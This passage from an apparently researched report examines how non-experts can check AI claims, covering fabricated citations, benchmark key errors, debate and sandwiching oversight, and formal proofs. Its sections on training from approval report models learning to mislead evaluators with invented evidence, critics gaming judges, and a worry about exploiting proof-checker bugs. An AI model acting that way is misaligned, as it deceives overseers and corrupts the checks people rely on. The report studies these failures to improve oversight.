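The staff probably spent far longer cleaning up the articles than the contributors had spent on them. They cut some articles down to a few sentences, moved others back to draft pages and proposed some for deletion. Other Wikipedia editors cancelled several of the deletion proposals, including some for articles whose content was entirely made up. The Mustelodon hoax had survived in the same way in 2008, when someone objected to its deletion without giving a reason.

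The audit has no baseline for articles written by people. Students also misread sources and attach footnotes to the wrong sentences when they write without AI, and the staff did not report checking a sample of unflagged articles in the same way. If a third of those also failed verification, AI would account for only part of the problem. Most human-written articles are unlikely to fail on nearly every cited sentence, so AI probably made the problem much worse, but the audit cannot show by how much.

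Wiki Education began using Pangram to check participants' edits almost as they made them, and emailed people whose text it flagged as AI-written. Based on the earlier trend, the organisation had expected about 25% of participants to add AI-written text to live articles in autumn 2025, but Pangram flagged 5%. It also wrongly flagged some bibliographies and outlines, so staff stopped sending automatic warnings for those exercises.

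Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (July 2026) reported that the share of student work flagged in a term had fallen from a peak in spring 2025 to just above 10%, with most of the flagged work in drafts and exercises. The staff now treat a flag only as a reason to look closer. They remove flagged text from live articles and ask the contributor to quote the passage that supports each claim; if the contributor can, the text may return. This moves the work of checking from the reviewer to the contributor. It depends on honest quotations, but a student's instructor can often check them.

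The fall in flagged work is encouraging, but AI-written text may not have fallen by as much. Wiki Education has no good way to measure how much of it Pangram misses, and some students may have started using tools that disguise it.

The same fault appears in translations, even though the translator starts from an existing article. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes a dispute over translators working with an organisation called OKA. Their AI-assisted articles contained statements that failed verification. Editors decided to let the programme continue but to block individual translators after repeated warnings.

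### Fabricated references in research papers

Volunteers and students often review articles outside their field, but expert reviewers also appear to miss fabricated references. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has three to five experts review each paper. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, listed 100 fabricated references in 53 of the papers accepted for the 2025 conference.

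According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), GPTZero's software scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and flagged references it could not find in academic databases or on the web. Employees then checked every flagged reference to rule out real works that were obscure or too recent for the databases. The company profits from publicity about fabricated references, but it published its list, so anyone can repeat the searches.

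The reviewers had little time to check references. The main research track of NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 12,343 two years earlier, according to Fortune. Researchers may also habitually trust references. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed 94 researchers and found that 41.5% copied reference records into their papers without checking them, and 44.4% took no action when they came across a suspicious reference. The sample is small, but it suggests that researchers who notice a problem often don't act on it.

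Some fabricated references are especially convincing to experts. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, gives an example with a real title and the correct conference but the wrong authors. The people named were all prominent in the field, but they had not written any paper together that year. A reviewer who recognised the names might have found the reference more credible than a newcomer would.

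Several groups have looked for fabricated references on a larger scale. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covers computational linguistics conferences run by the ACL, the field's main association. Its researchers compared every cited title with a database of papers and searched by hand for those without a match. *GhostCite* covers leading conferences in AI and computer security. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran their own checking program on four conferences, including NeurIPS and USENIX Security. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers with about 97 million references.

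| Papers | Share affected | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 (GPTZero) | 53 of 4,841 (1.1%) | At least one reference confirmed as fabricated |
| ACL conferences, 2024–25 (*HalluCitation Matters*) | about 300 of 17,842 (1.7%) | At least one cited work that the researchers could not find |
| AI and security, 2020–25 (*GhostCite*) | 604 of 56,381 (1.1%) | At least one invalid or fabricated reference |
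| NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 (Russinovich and colleagues) | about 5% | At least two likely fabricated references |
| Biomedical papers, 2023 (*Hallucination Detector*) | 1 in 2,828 (0.04%) | At least one fabricated reference |
| Biomedical papers, early 2026 (*Hallucination Detector*) | 1 in 277 (0.4%) | At least one fabricated reference |

Most of the shares are small, but they are growing. The biomedical rate rose tenfold in about three years. At SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* found 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

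The two estimates for NeurIPS 2025 are far apart, even though the higher one counts only papers with at least two bad references. GPTZero listed only bad references that its employees had confirmed, while Russinovich and colleagues counted likely cases, including real papers cited with mostly wrong authors. Their program may also have made mistakes. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) shows how large such errors can be. Its first version reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated. Rereading the references from the papers' source files gave a rate of about 0.14%, because the original method had extracted and classified many real references wrongly.

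Checking by hand still matters. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as fabricated. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), ICLR, another AI conference, automatically checked its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications before review, but it reported a significant rate of false alarms.

None of these studies measures the share of fabricated references that reviewers catch, because they examined published papers, and a reference that a reviewer had questioned would normally have been removed before publication. They do show that many get through, even though finding them is cheap. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one large scan at about four cents a paper, which would come to roughly $210 for all the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. They found likely fabrications in award-winning papers too. A fabricated reference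 means that a paper's authors did not check what they were citing, though it does not prove that the paper's results are wrong.

### Courts and archives

Court filings get a more hostile reading. In 2023, a passenger's lawyers in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers told the court they could not find the decisions, and Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 fine. A public database of such cases kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred by the end of 2025.

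An opposing lawyer has the motive and the means to catch a fabricated decision. A client is paying for the work, exposing the fabrication helps win the case, and legal databases cover published decisions so thoroughly that a failed search is strong evidence of fabrication. This protection is weaker if the other side has no lawyer. The database of fabrications includes only those that somebody caught, so we can't tell from it how many went undetected.

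AI can also misreport real decisions. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew one of his opinions after a lawyer in the case pointed out that it attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them. Neals later said that an intern had used ChatGPT. The lawyer had to read the decisions to find the problem.

Archivists and librarians encounter fabricated references when people ask to see the documents. In late 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and similar tools could invent references to its archives. It added that if a document could not be found, that did not mean the archive was withholding it. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Scientific American that about 15% of the reference questions her library received by email appeared to be AI-generated, including requests for works or records that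 did not exist.

The archivist catches the error here because the user asks for the document instead of citing it unseen. But Falls said it was much harder for her staff to prove that a unique record did not exist. Unlike a published book, a letter may survive in a single box, and the catalogue may describe only the box. So an archivist can spend hours looking for an invented letter and still not be sure it doesn't exist, while people with genuine requests wait.

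### Wrong answers in the answer key

Developers test AI systems against answer keys, so a mistake in a key can make a correct answer look wrong. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions with answers and explanations. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and made everyone with an accepted question a co-author.

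For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers with graduate degrees assessed questions in their own fields. Their main task was to decide whether each question met the guidelines, and they did not have to verify an answer's full explanation if this would take more than five minutes. Five minutes is rarely enough to work out the answer independently when a question is meant to be at the limit of human knowledge.

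The organisers' selection method made this problem worse. They tested each question on several leading AI models before submission and generally kept it only if the models failed. If the answer key was wrong, a model that gave the right answer counted as failing, and the question was kept. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and that the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 good questions and keeps 190, along with all 50 bad ones. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

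In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for biology, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading according to published research, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse combined human review with an AI analysis of the literature, and released a smaller set of vetted questions.

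The organisers replied in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of their paper published in Nature. They had hired students from leading American universities to solve samples of the questions in full. Disputed questions went back and forth between the students, the organisers and the question writers until they agreed. From this, the organisers estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole exam. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count against a question.

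Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how many experts must object. The organisers had a good reason to ask for more than one, because a reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others doubted. But an author with a prize or a co-authorship at stake may also be hard to persuade.

The organisers also defended questions based on the question writers' own laboratory experience, which others may be unable to confirm from published work. Such an answer may be correct, but it makes poor ground truth because nobody else can tell a model's mistake from the question writer's. The organisers ran a public scheme for reporting errors and promised a regularly updated edition, HLE-Rolling.

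Researchers at Alibaba have since reviewed the whole exam (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*). Outside experts judged each question and answer, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. The researchers' own experts made the final decisions, accepting 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some revisions fixed the wording or the explanation rather than a wrong answer.

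Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected version of the exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. Some of the increase may come from the method. The reviewers could see the models' answers, which may have drawn their attention to errors that had lowered the models' scores, and Alibaba develops models that take the exam. But two teams of experts had to propose each repair independently, so they are less likely to have simply adopted the models' answers.

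The 689 uncertain questions make up more than a quarter of the exam. Experts could not agree on some of them, and for others the reviewers lacked the necessary knowledge or would have needed an outside authority. Zhai and colleagues published these questions with a note on the kind of specialist who might settle each one.

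## Can people without the expertise supervise an AI's claims?

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Philosophers now call this the novice/expert problem. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) discusses a layperson who must choose between two experts who disagree, without the time or ability to become an expert. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in experts blind. Goldman thought this too pessimistic, because people who cannot follow an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking those reasons are good.

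Alvin Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which belong to the expert's field and which a novice cannot judge, from exoteric statements, which a novice can judge. The date of an obscure treaty is esoteric for almost everybody.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help a novice choose between experts:

1. The arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's.
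2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Assessments by people qualified to judge the experts, including degrees and licences.
4. Interests or biases that might distort an expert's opinion.
5. The experts' track records.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the date of a treaty. The chatbot can argue for its answer, but mostly with specialist claims that the student cannot judge. Goldman suggests watching how experts handle each other's arguments instead. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more. He warns against relying on quick, smooth replies, since a practised debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing much. A chatbot's replies are almost always quick and smooth, and nobody is there to rebut them unless the student arranges it.

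The student could ask a second chatbot, but its agreement may add no evidence. Goldman shows that this can be true even if the second expert does not always follow the first. Agreement is evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If both chatbots rely on the same web page, the second might give the same date 80% of the time whether or not that date is right, so the student would learn nothing from its agreement. If the chatbots disagreed, the student would at least know that one of the dates is wrong.

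The closest equivalent to a degree for a model is a test score. But a score on a test such as AA-Omniscience averages results across many topics, and the treaty may not fall under any of them.

A source's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A chatbot has no obvious stake in a seventeenth-century treaty, but it can still be wrong about it. Evidence about interests is more useful for commercial questions, where the student can see whether the answer cites a company's own press release.

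Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because some claims that only experts can assess at first can later be checked by anyone. In 2000, few people could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see for themselves. People who keep getting such predictions right probably know something that others don't. A chatbot can build a similar record by writing code that works. But the student may never find out whether the treaty date was right, and success with code is weak evidence that a chatbot is reliable about treaties. Testing it on history the student already knows would be more informative, though that history is probably better documented than the treaty.

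Huang's *Track Records* describes a computer simulation of a community whose members could see each other's track records perfectly. Under plausible conditions, choosing whom to believe by those records still lowered the community's overall accuracy and kept it from identifying its real experts.

### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

In some fields, novices have no useful track record by which to judge experts. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" when people need the expertise themselves to recognise who has it. A field is an island if it has no test whose result an outsider can understand, and if no other field with such a test depends on it.

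Car repair is not an island, because a customer can tell whether the car starts. Outsiders can't test particle physics so directly, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen considers morality and art the most likely islands. He calls a subject a "cognitive swamp" if tests exist but are difficult or obscure, and suggests that high finance was one before the mortgage crash.

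Some philosophers conclude that expert advice is useless in subjects where novices cannot tell who the experts are. Nguyen disagrees. He argues that people with moderately good judgement can still find good advisers, but people with bad judgement will tend to choose bad advisers, who then make their judgement worse. He calls this a runaway echo chamber and argues that it can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. Similarly, a chatbot user with mistaken ideas about a subject could reject correct answers and keep asking until one seems right.

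In most niche topics, people without the expertise can probably supervise only some of an AI's claims. They can check a lot with simple tests, such as ShelfSkewed's search for a book or Yifan's look at a footnote. They are much less able to tell whether a historian, or a chatbot, has correctly interpreted a real letter written in an old script.

### What non-experts achieve with a search engine

Web access does not necessarily make up for missing expertise. In *GPQA* (2023), Rein and colleagues had specialists write difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field answered about 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields got only 34%, although they could search the web and typically spent over half an hour on each question. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

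The question writers earned bonuses for questions that outsiders got wrong, so the test shows how badly a search can fail, not how badly it usually does. The test also measured whether people could find an answer, which may be harder than judging one that comes with an explanation. AI models have since scored higher than the specialists, so non-experts now have to supervise systems that answer such questions far better than they can.

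People do better on ordinary claims. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 people to use online research to judge sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time on average, and the majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. People spent only about two and a half minutes on each sentence.

The scoring limits what this experiment can show about niche topics. Jain and colleagues counted "unsupported" as inaccurate, so a true claim that nobody could confirm online could count as an error. They also marked "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, though it may be the most sensible verdict on an obscure subject.

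The researchers also gave some people help from an AI fact-checker. People relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict and confidence. When it showed only search results and quotations from the sources, they avoided overrelying on it and their accuracy improved, but even this help stopped working as they gained practice.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed a design for testing methods of supervision. It became known as sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people:

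1. Researchers choose a task that the model can do better than non-experts, but that experts can judge.
2. Non-experts try to get correct answers from the model without any help from the experts.
3. The experts grade the results.

If the non-experts' answers come close to the experts', the method has worked. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in which people answered questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants did better than the assistant alone and better than they did without it.

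Sandwiching uses experts to test an oversight method, which non-experts then apply without them. This is efficient if one test can justify using the method on thousands of questions. But on a niche topic, the experts needed for the test may be the only ones in the world, or there may be none. Researchers therefore usually test well-documented subjects and hope that the results carry over. The approach also fails if the model becomes better than every available expert, because nobody can then grade its answers.

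### How debate between AI systems works

A student who consults one chatbot hears no opposing argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a way to provide one in 2018. In a typical version, it works as follows:

1. Two AI systems, often copies of the same model, each receive a different answer to defend.
2. Each generates an argument for its answer.
3. Each receives the other's argument and generates a reply, for a fixed number of rounds.
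4. A judge, who knows less than the systems do, reads the exchange and chooses an answer.
5. If the debate is part of training, developers reward the winning system, which makes similar arguments more likely in future.

The debate proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best way to win is to defend the truth. The judge does not have to examine everything, because each debater has a reason to point out the weakest part of the other's case. The judge might settle a dispute over when a war ended by checking whether a particular page of a book gives the year as 1661.

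Early experiments with debate had mixed results. In a 2022 experiment, short debates did not help people answer questions about long stories. In 2024, Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a story and quote from it, while the judges saw only the debate. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) criticises this kind of comparison because judges without a debate also have less information. In the 2024 experiment, the quotations may have helped the judges as much as the arguments did.

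In other 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues used AI judges and found that debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly when the debaters had no hidden text to draw on. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), as cited by Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If two copies of a model have both failed to learn a treaty's date, they cannot supply it by debating each other.

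### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues ran the most relevant recent experiment with human judges. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. In the main condition, 92 people chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser told to defend either the true statement or the false one.

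| | Debate (92 people) | Lone adviser (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 (41%) | 41 (51%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right afterwards | 53 (58%) | 39 (49%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58%, then 68% | 57%, then 73% |

Debate corrected many more people than it misled. The lone adviser misled about as many as it corrected, yet left people more confident. Chatbot users normally have a lone adviser too, although an ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to defend a falsehood. A more capable adviser may make matters worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with more capable advisers and became less accurate as a result.

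These results do not prove that debate is much better. The debate group started lower, which left more room to improve, and the gap between the two final scores is small enough to be due to chance. After reading a debate, 42% of people still chose the false statement. Voting helped somewhat. When the researchers grouped judges of the same debate into threes and gave confident judges more weight, 65% of the groups were right. Discussing the question after the debate did not make people more accurate.

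An exchange about supersonic aircraft shows why debate can work. One debater argued that the United States had restricted an existing market in the 1970s, noting that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody could ban something that did not functionally exist. A judge who remembers Concorde can settle this without knowing American aviation policy. A debate about an obscure treaty may never reach a fact the judge already knows.

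The researchers wrote the statements using reliable sources, but no specialists checked them. One of the supposedly true statements was that 3D printing had made it possible to fabricate human organs. Some specialists might dispute this, depending on what counts as an organ.

Judges' prior beliefs also affect how much debate helps them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs but by only 4.7% for sceptics. Most people have heard a great deal about COVID-19. On a niche topic, judges may have fewer mistaken beliefs to overcome, but they also have less knowledge to help them spot a false argument.

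### Winning through presentation

A debater can also win by exploiting surface cues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. In their study, 369 people each judged one AI-written debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story they had not read. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect.

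In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to make them longer, fill them with jargon, include logical fallacies or give undue weight to an early piece of information. The altered side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Extra length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but there were too few judges to establish the effect of any single tactic.

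The researchers had kept only altered debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so these examples were unusually effective. But the debaters had instructions not to invent evidence. A system that invented a witness or a document might have had a larger effect, since the judges could not check the story.

Overall, judges did little better than guessing. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking first may be an advantage, but the experiment used only four stories and kept the speaking order fixed for each, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

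Only 30% of the judges correctly identified which side used the tactic, and those who did were less likely to vote for that side. Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their decision were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Telling judges to look for such evidence might help, though those who noticed it may also have been more careful readers.

### Training on approval

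A person who misjudges one answer lets one error through, but if developers train a model on such judgements, the mistakes can affect millions of later answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people approve of, so the method rewards accuracy only as far as people can recognise it.

Suppose evaluators approve every answer in which they notice no mistake, but approve "I don't know" only half the time. A model has a guess that is 10% likely to be right. On a familiar subject where evaluators notice 80% of errors, they would approve the guess 28% of the time, so training favours "I don't know". On a niche topic where they notice 2% of errors, they would approve it 98% of the time, so training favours guessing. The model would therefore learn to guess on the subjects where people are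 least likely to catch its errors.

Wen and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing. Their models answered questions about long passages and wrote computer programs, and evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge each result. After the models were trained, evaluators approved more of their answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

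Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but they learned to support wrong answers about the passages with invented or selectively chosen evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests. These evaluators lacked only time, since they could consult the passage or run the program. On a niche topic, evaluators might not have the evidence at all and would have to rely even more on presentation. For example, a model trained on the verdicts of the workers who told hoaxes from real Wikipedia articles 66% of the time would learn to add text and links.

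Debate may reduce the problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using approval from a weaker AI judge in place of human approval. Without an opponent, the model's answers became less accurate as training continued, even though the judge approved more of them. When the same model also learned to write criticisms of its solutions for the judge to read, accuracy held up for much longer.

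Criticism raised peak accuracy modestly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained the model directly on correct answers. Criticism also made accuracy more stable, which may matter more because developers without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall.

Training also taught the critic to exploit the judge. The judge favoured longer criticisms, so in early tests without a word limit, the criticisms grew much longer and the critic won almost every time. The researchers restored the balance by limiting criticisms to 150 words, although this can prevent a critic from explaining a complicated mistake. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate, but critics learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections.

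None of this later work repeats Wen and colleagues' experiment with human evaluators and obscure facts. Mathematics also suits debate, because a critic can point to a faulty step that the judge can examine on the page.

### When can a weak judge be enough?

Supporters of scalable oversight often argue that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Finding the two prime factors of a large number can take enormous effort, while checking them takes one multiplication. A historian may spend a week finding the letter that dates a treaty, but someone who has the letter can read the date in seconds. On this view, a weak judge can supervise a much stronger system as long as the system has to present its evidence and an opponent looks for flaws. Debate corrected 19 people and misled 4, which is some evidence for this view.

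Critics can reply that the comparison assumes the judge has the letter. If two debaters quote different letters from an archive the judge cannot visit, the judge can only go by the style of their arguments and their reputations. Checking work can also take longer than producing it when the producer does not care about accuracy, as it probably did when Wiki Education's staff reviewed AI-written articles.

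None of the recent debate experiments settles this disagreement, because all of them used questions whose answers were already known. Carro and colleagues told their judges not to look anything up, and Liu and colleagues withheld the detective story from theirs. Hiding the answer is a reasonable way to simulate a judge's ignorance, but it does not simulate a topic that the debaters may not understand either. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also notes that simple forms of debate assume both sides will really oppose each other. Two copies of a model might accept the same false premise and argue only about details.

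Debate could still be useful on niche topics if it turned a question that needs an expert into one that needs only access to a document. An archivist in Lisbon who knows nothing about a border war could confirm the date on a letter, as long as the letter still exists and the debaters have identified it correctly. The archivist could not settle a disagreement among specialists about what the letter means. Researchers could test how often debate helps by choosing questions whose evidence exists only in archives. They could let some judges request one document, give the others only the debate, and then have a specialist establish the answers.

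## Which checks can machines take over?

A program could repeat ShelfSkewed's catalogue search or Yifan's look at a footnote for every article on Wikipedia, as long as it has something to compare each claim with. A formal proof contains almost everything needed to check it. Checking a citation requires the cited work, and checking an unsourced claim requires other documents or whatever a model learned in training.

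### Proofs that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half, but the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

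A mathematician or an AI system writes a proof in Lean by first stating the theorem in code and then supplying the steps. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic assumptions called axioms. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it looks.

The certification, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), applies four criteria:

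1. The statement in code means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. Every step of the proof is valid.

Only the first criterion requires a mathematician's judgement. Experts had already vetted the statement, because it was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two programs compared the statements, and several independently written checkers examined the steps. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files on university computers, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

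The checkers are software, so they can have bugs. AI models became good at finding such bugs in 2026, and people began to worry that an AI system might exploit one instead of proving its theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not seen a system try this unless asked to. Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner wrote one that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

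People must still confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives an example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove the false version, so people would notice this mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because the kernel would accept a proof of it.

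Something similar can happen when a paper comes with Lean code. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had checked the code could easily have assumed it did.

Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, now has a formal proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions.

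Even so, formal proof greatly reduces the need for experts, because a few people who understand a statement can vouch for a proof that none of them has read. Producing formal proofs has also become much faster. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

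People can know that a theorem is true without knowing why. Rubinstein has been using AI to help write a guide to the Riemann proof for human readers. The guide's second version was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

This method works only for claims that follow from definitions, so it can't check the date of a treaty. Machines can check a few facts about documents in a similar way, such as whether an ISBN's check digit is right, but two of the three invented books in the Bicholim article had valid ISBNs.

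### References

A program can look for a cited work in databases and catalogues, much as RetractionBot compares references with a list of retractions. The search takes little effort, but dealing with false alarms may take more. Suppose a program checks 10,000 references, of which ten are fabricated. If it catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones, somebody has to check about 109 flagged references to find the nine fabricated ones.

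Genuine references often contain small mistakes, so a checker needs a rule for which mistakes to ignore. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) checked 353 papers from four computing conferences, ignoring misspellings and a few missing words. It still found no trace of 38 references cited in 13 of the papers. A looser rule would cause fewer false alarms, but might also accept a real title with invented authors.

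Checking whether a source supports a sentence is harder, because the program must find the right passage and interpret it. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that write a research paper while automatic checks look for mistakes. In five runs by the system's developers, the checks stopped 85 errors, including citations that pointed nowhere and tables too wide for their column. They also raised eight false alarms. One check treated a statement that a result was not significant as a claim that it was. Exact quotations also failed, because the text extracted from PDFs contained joined letters and leftover hyphens from line breaks.

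An AI system can also misread a paper it has been given. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals. One scientist described an AI reviewer that misquoted a paper and then objected to the misquoted claim. Others noted that the AI had missed details in the supplementary material. A tool that made the same mistakes on Wikipedia could report a failed verification when the source supported the text.

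Wiki Education found that most of its flagged articles failed verification. In July 2026, it was still looking for an automated way to compare claims with sources. In the meantime, it planned an exercise in which students open the source cited for a flagged passage and try to verify the passage themselves.

Sources that a program cannot open are a greater problem on niche topics. If the program treats every unavailable source as a failure, it will cast doubt on honest articles based on printed books. If it lets them pass, a hoaxer can avoid the check by citing print, as the Bicholim hoaxer did. The program is most useful if it reports "could not check" separately from "does not support". It can also search for the book in catalogues, as ShelfSkewed did. Paywalled articles are easier to check because the abstract is usually free, but it may not include the detail in question.

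Even a title search can go wrong with foreign-language works. A catalogue may list a book under its original title, a transliteration or a translation, so a strict search will miss real books. A looser search can approve false citations, such as Zhemao's citation of a nonexistent Chinese translation of Sergey Solovyov's history of Russia. A program that accepted any edition would have matched it to the Russian original.

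The large audits of fabricated references covered AI, computing and biomedicine, where most papers are in online databases. The tools they used would probably perform worse on papers about the history of Portuguese Goa.

### Contradictions between documents

Some claims have no source to check, but another document may contradict them. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a system called CLAIRE to find contradictions within the English Wikipedia. It takes a short statement from an article, searches the encyclopedia for related passages, and looks up unfamiliar terms and people who share a name. A language model then scores the statement from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to conflict with something else in the encyclopedia.

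The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts from Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these contradicted something elsewhere on the site. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. If the sample is representative, tens of millions of statements on Wikipedia conflict with others. The true share is probably higher, since CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

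In one example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but the article on the title dated its creation to 1492, the year he was born. The conflict shows that at least one date is wrong, but an editor has to consult a source outside Wikipedia to find out which.

Nearly half of CLAIRE's flags in the random sample were false alarms. The system confused people who shared a name, and sometimes treated rounded numbers or a translated title as contradictions. On a harder test set, it scored 75.1% on AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen inconsistent fact above a randomly chosen consistent one. Guessing would score 50%.

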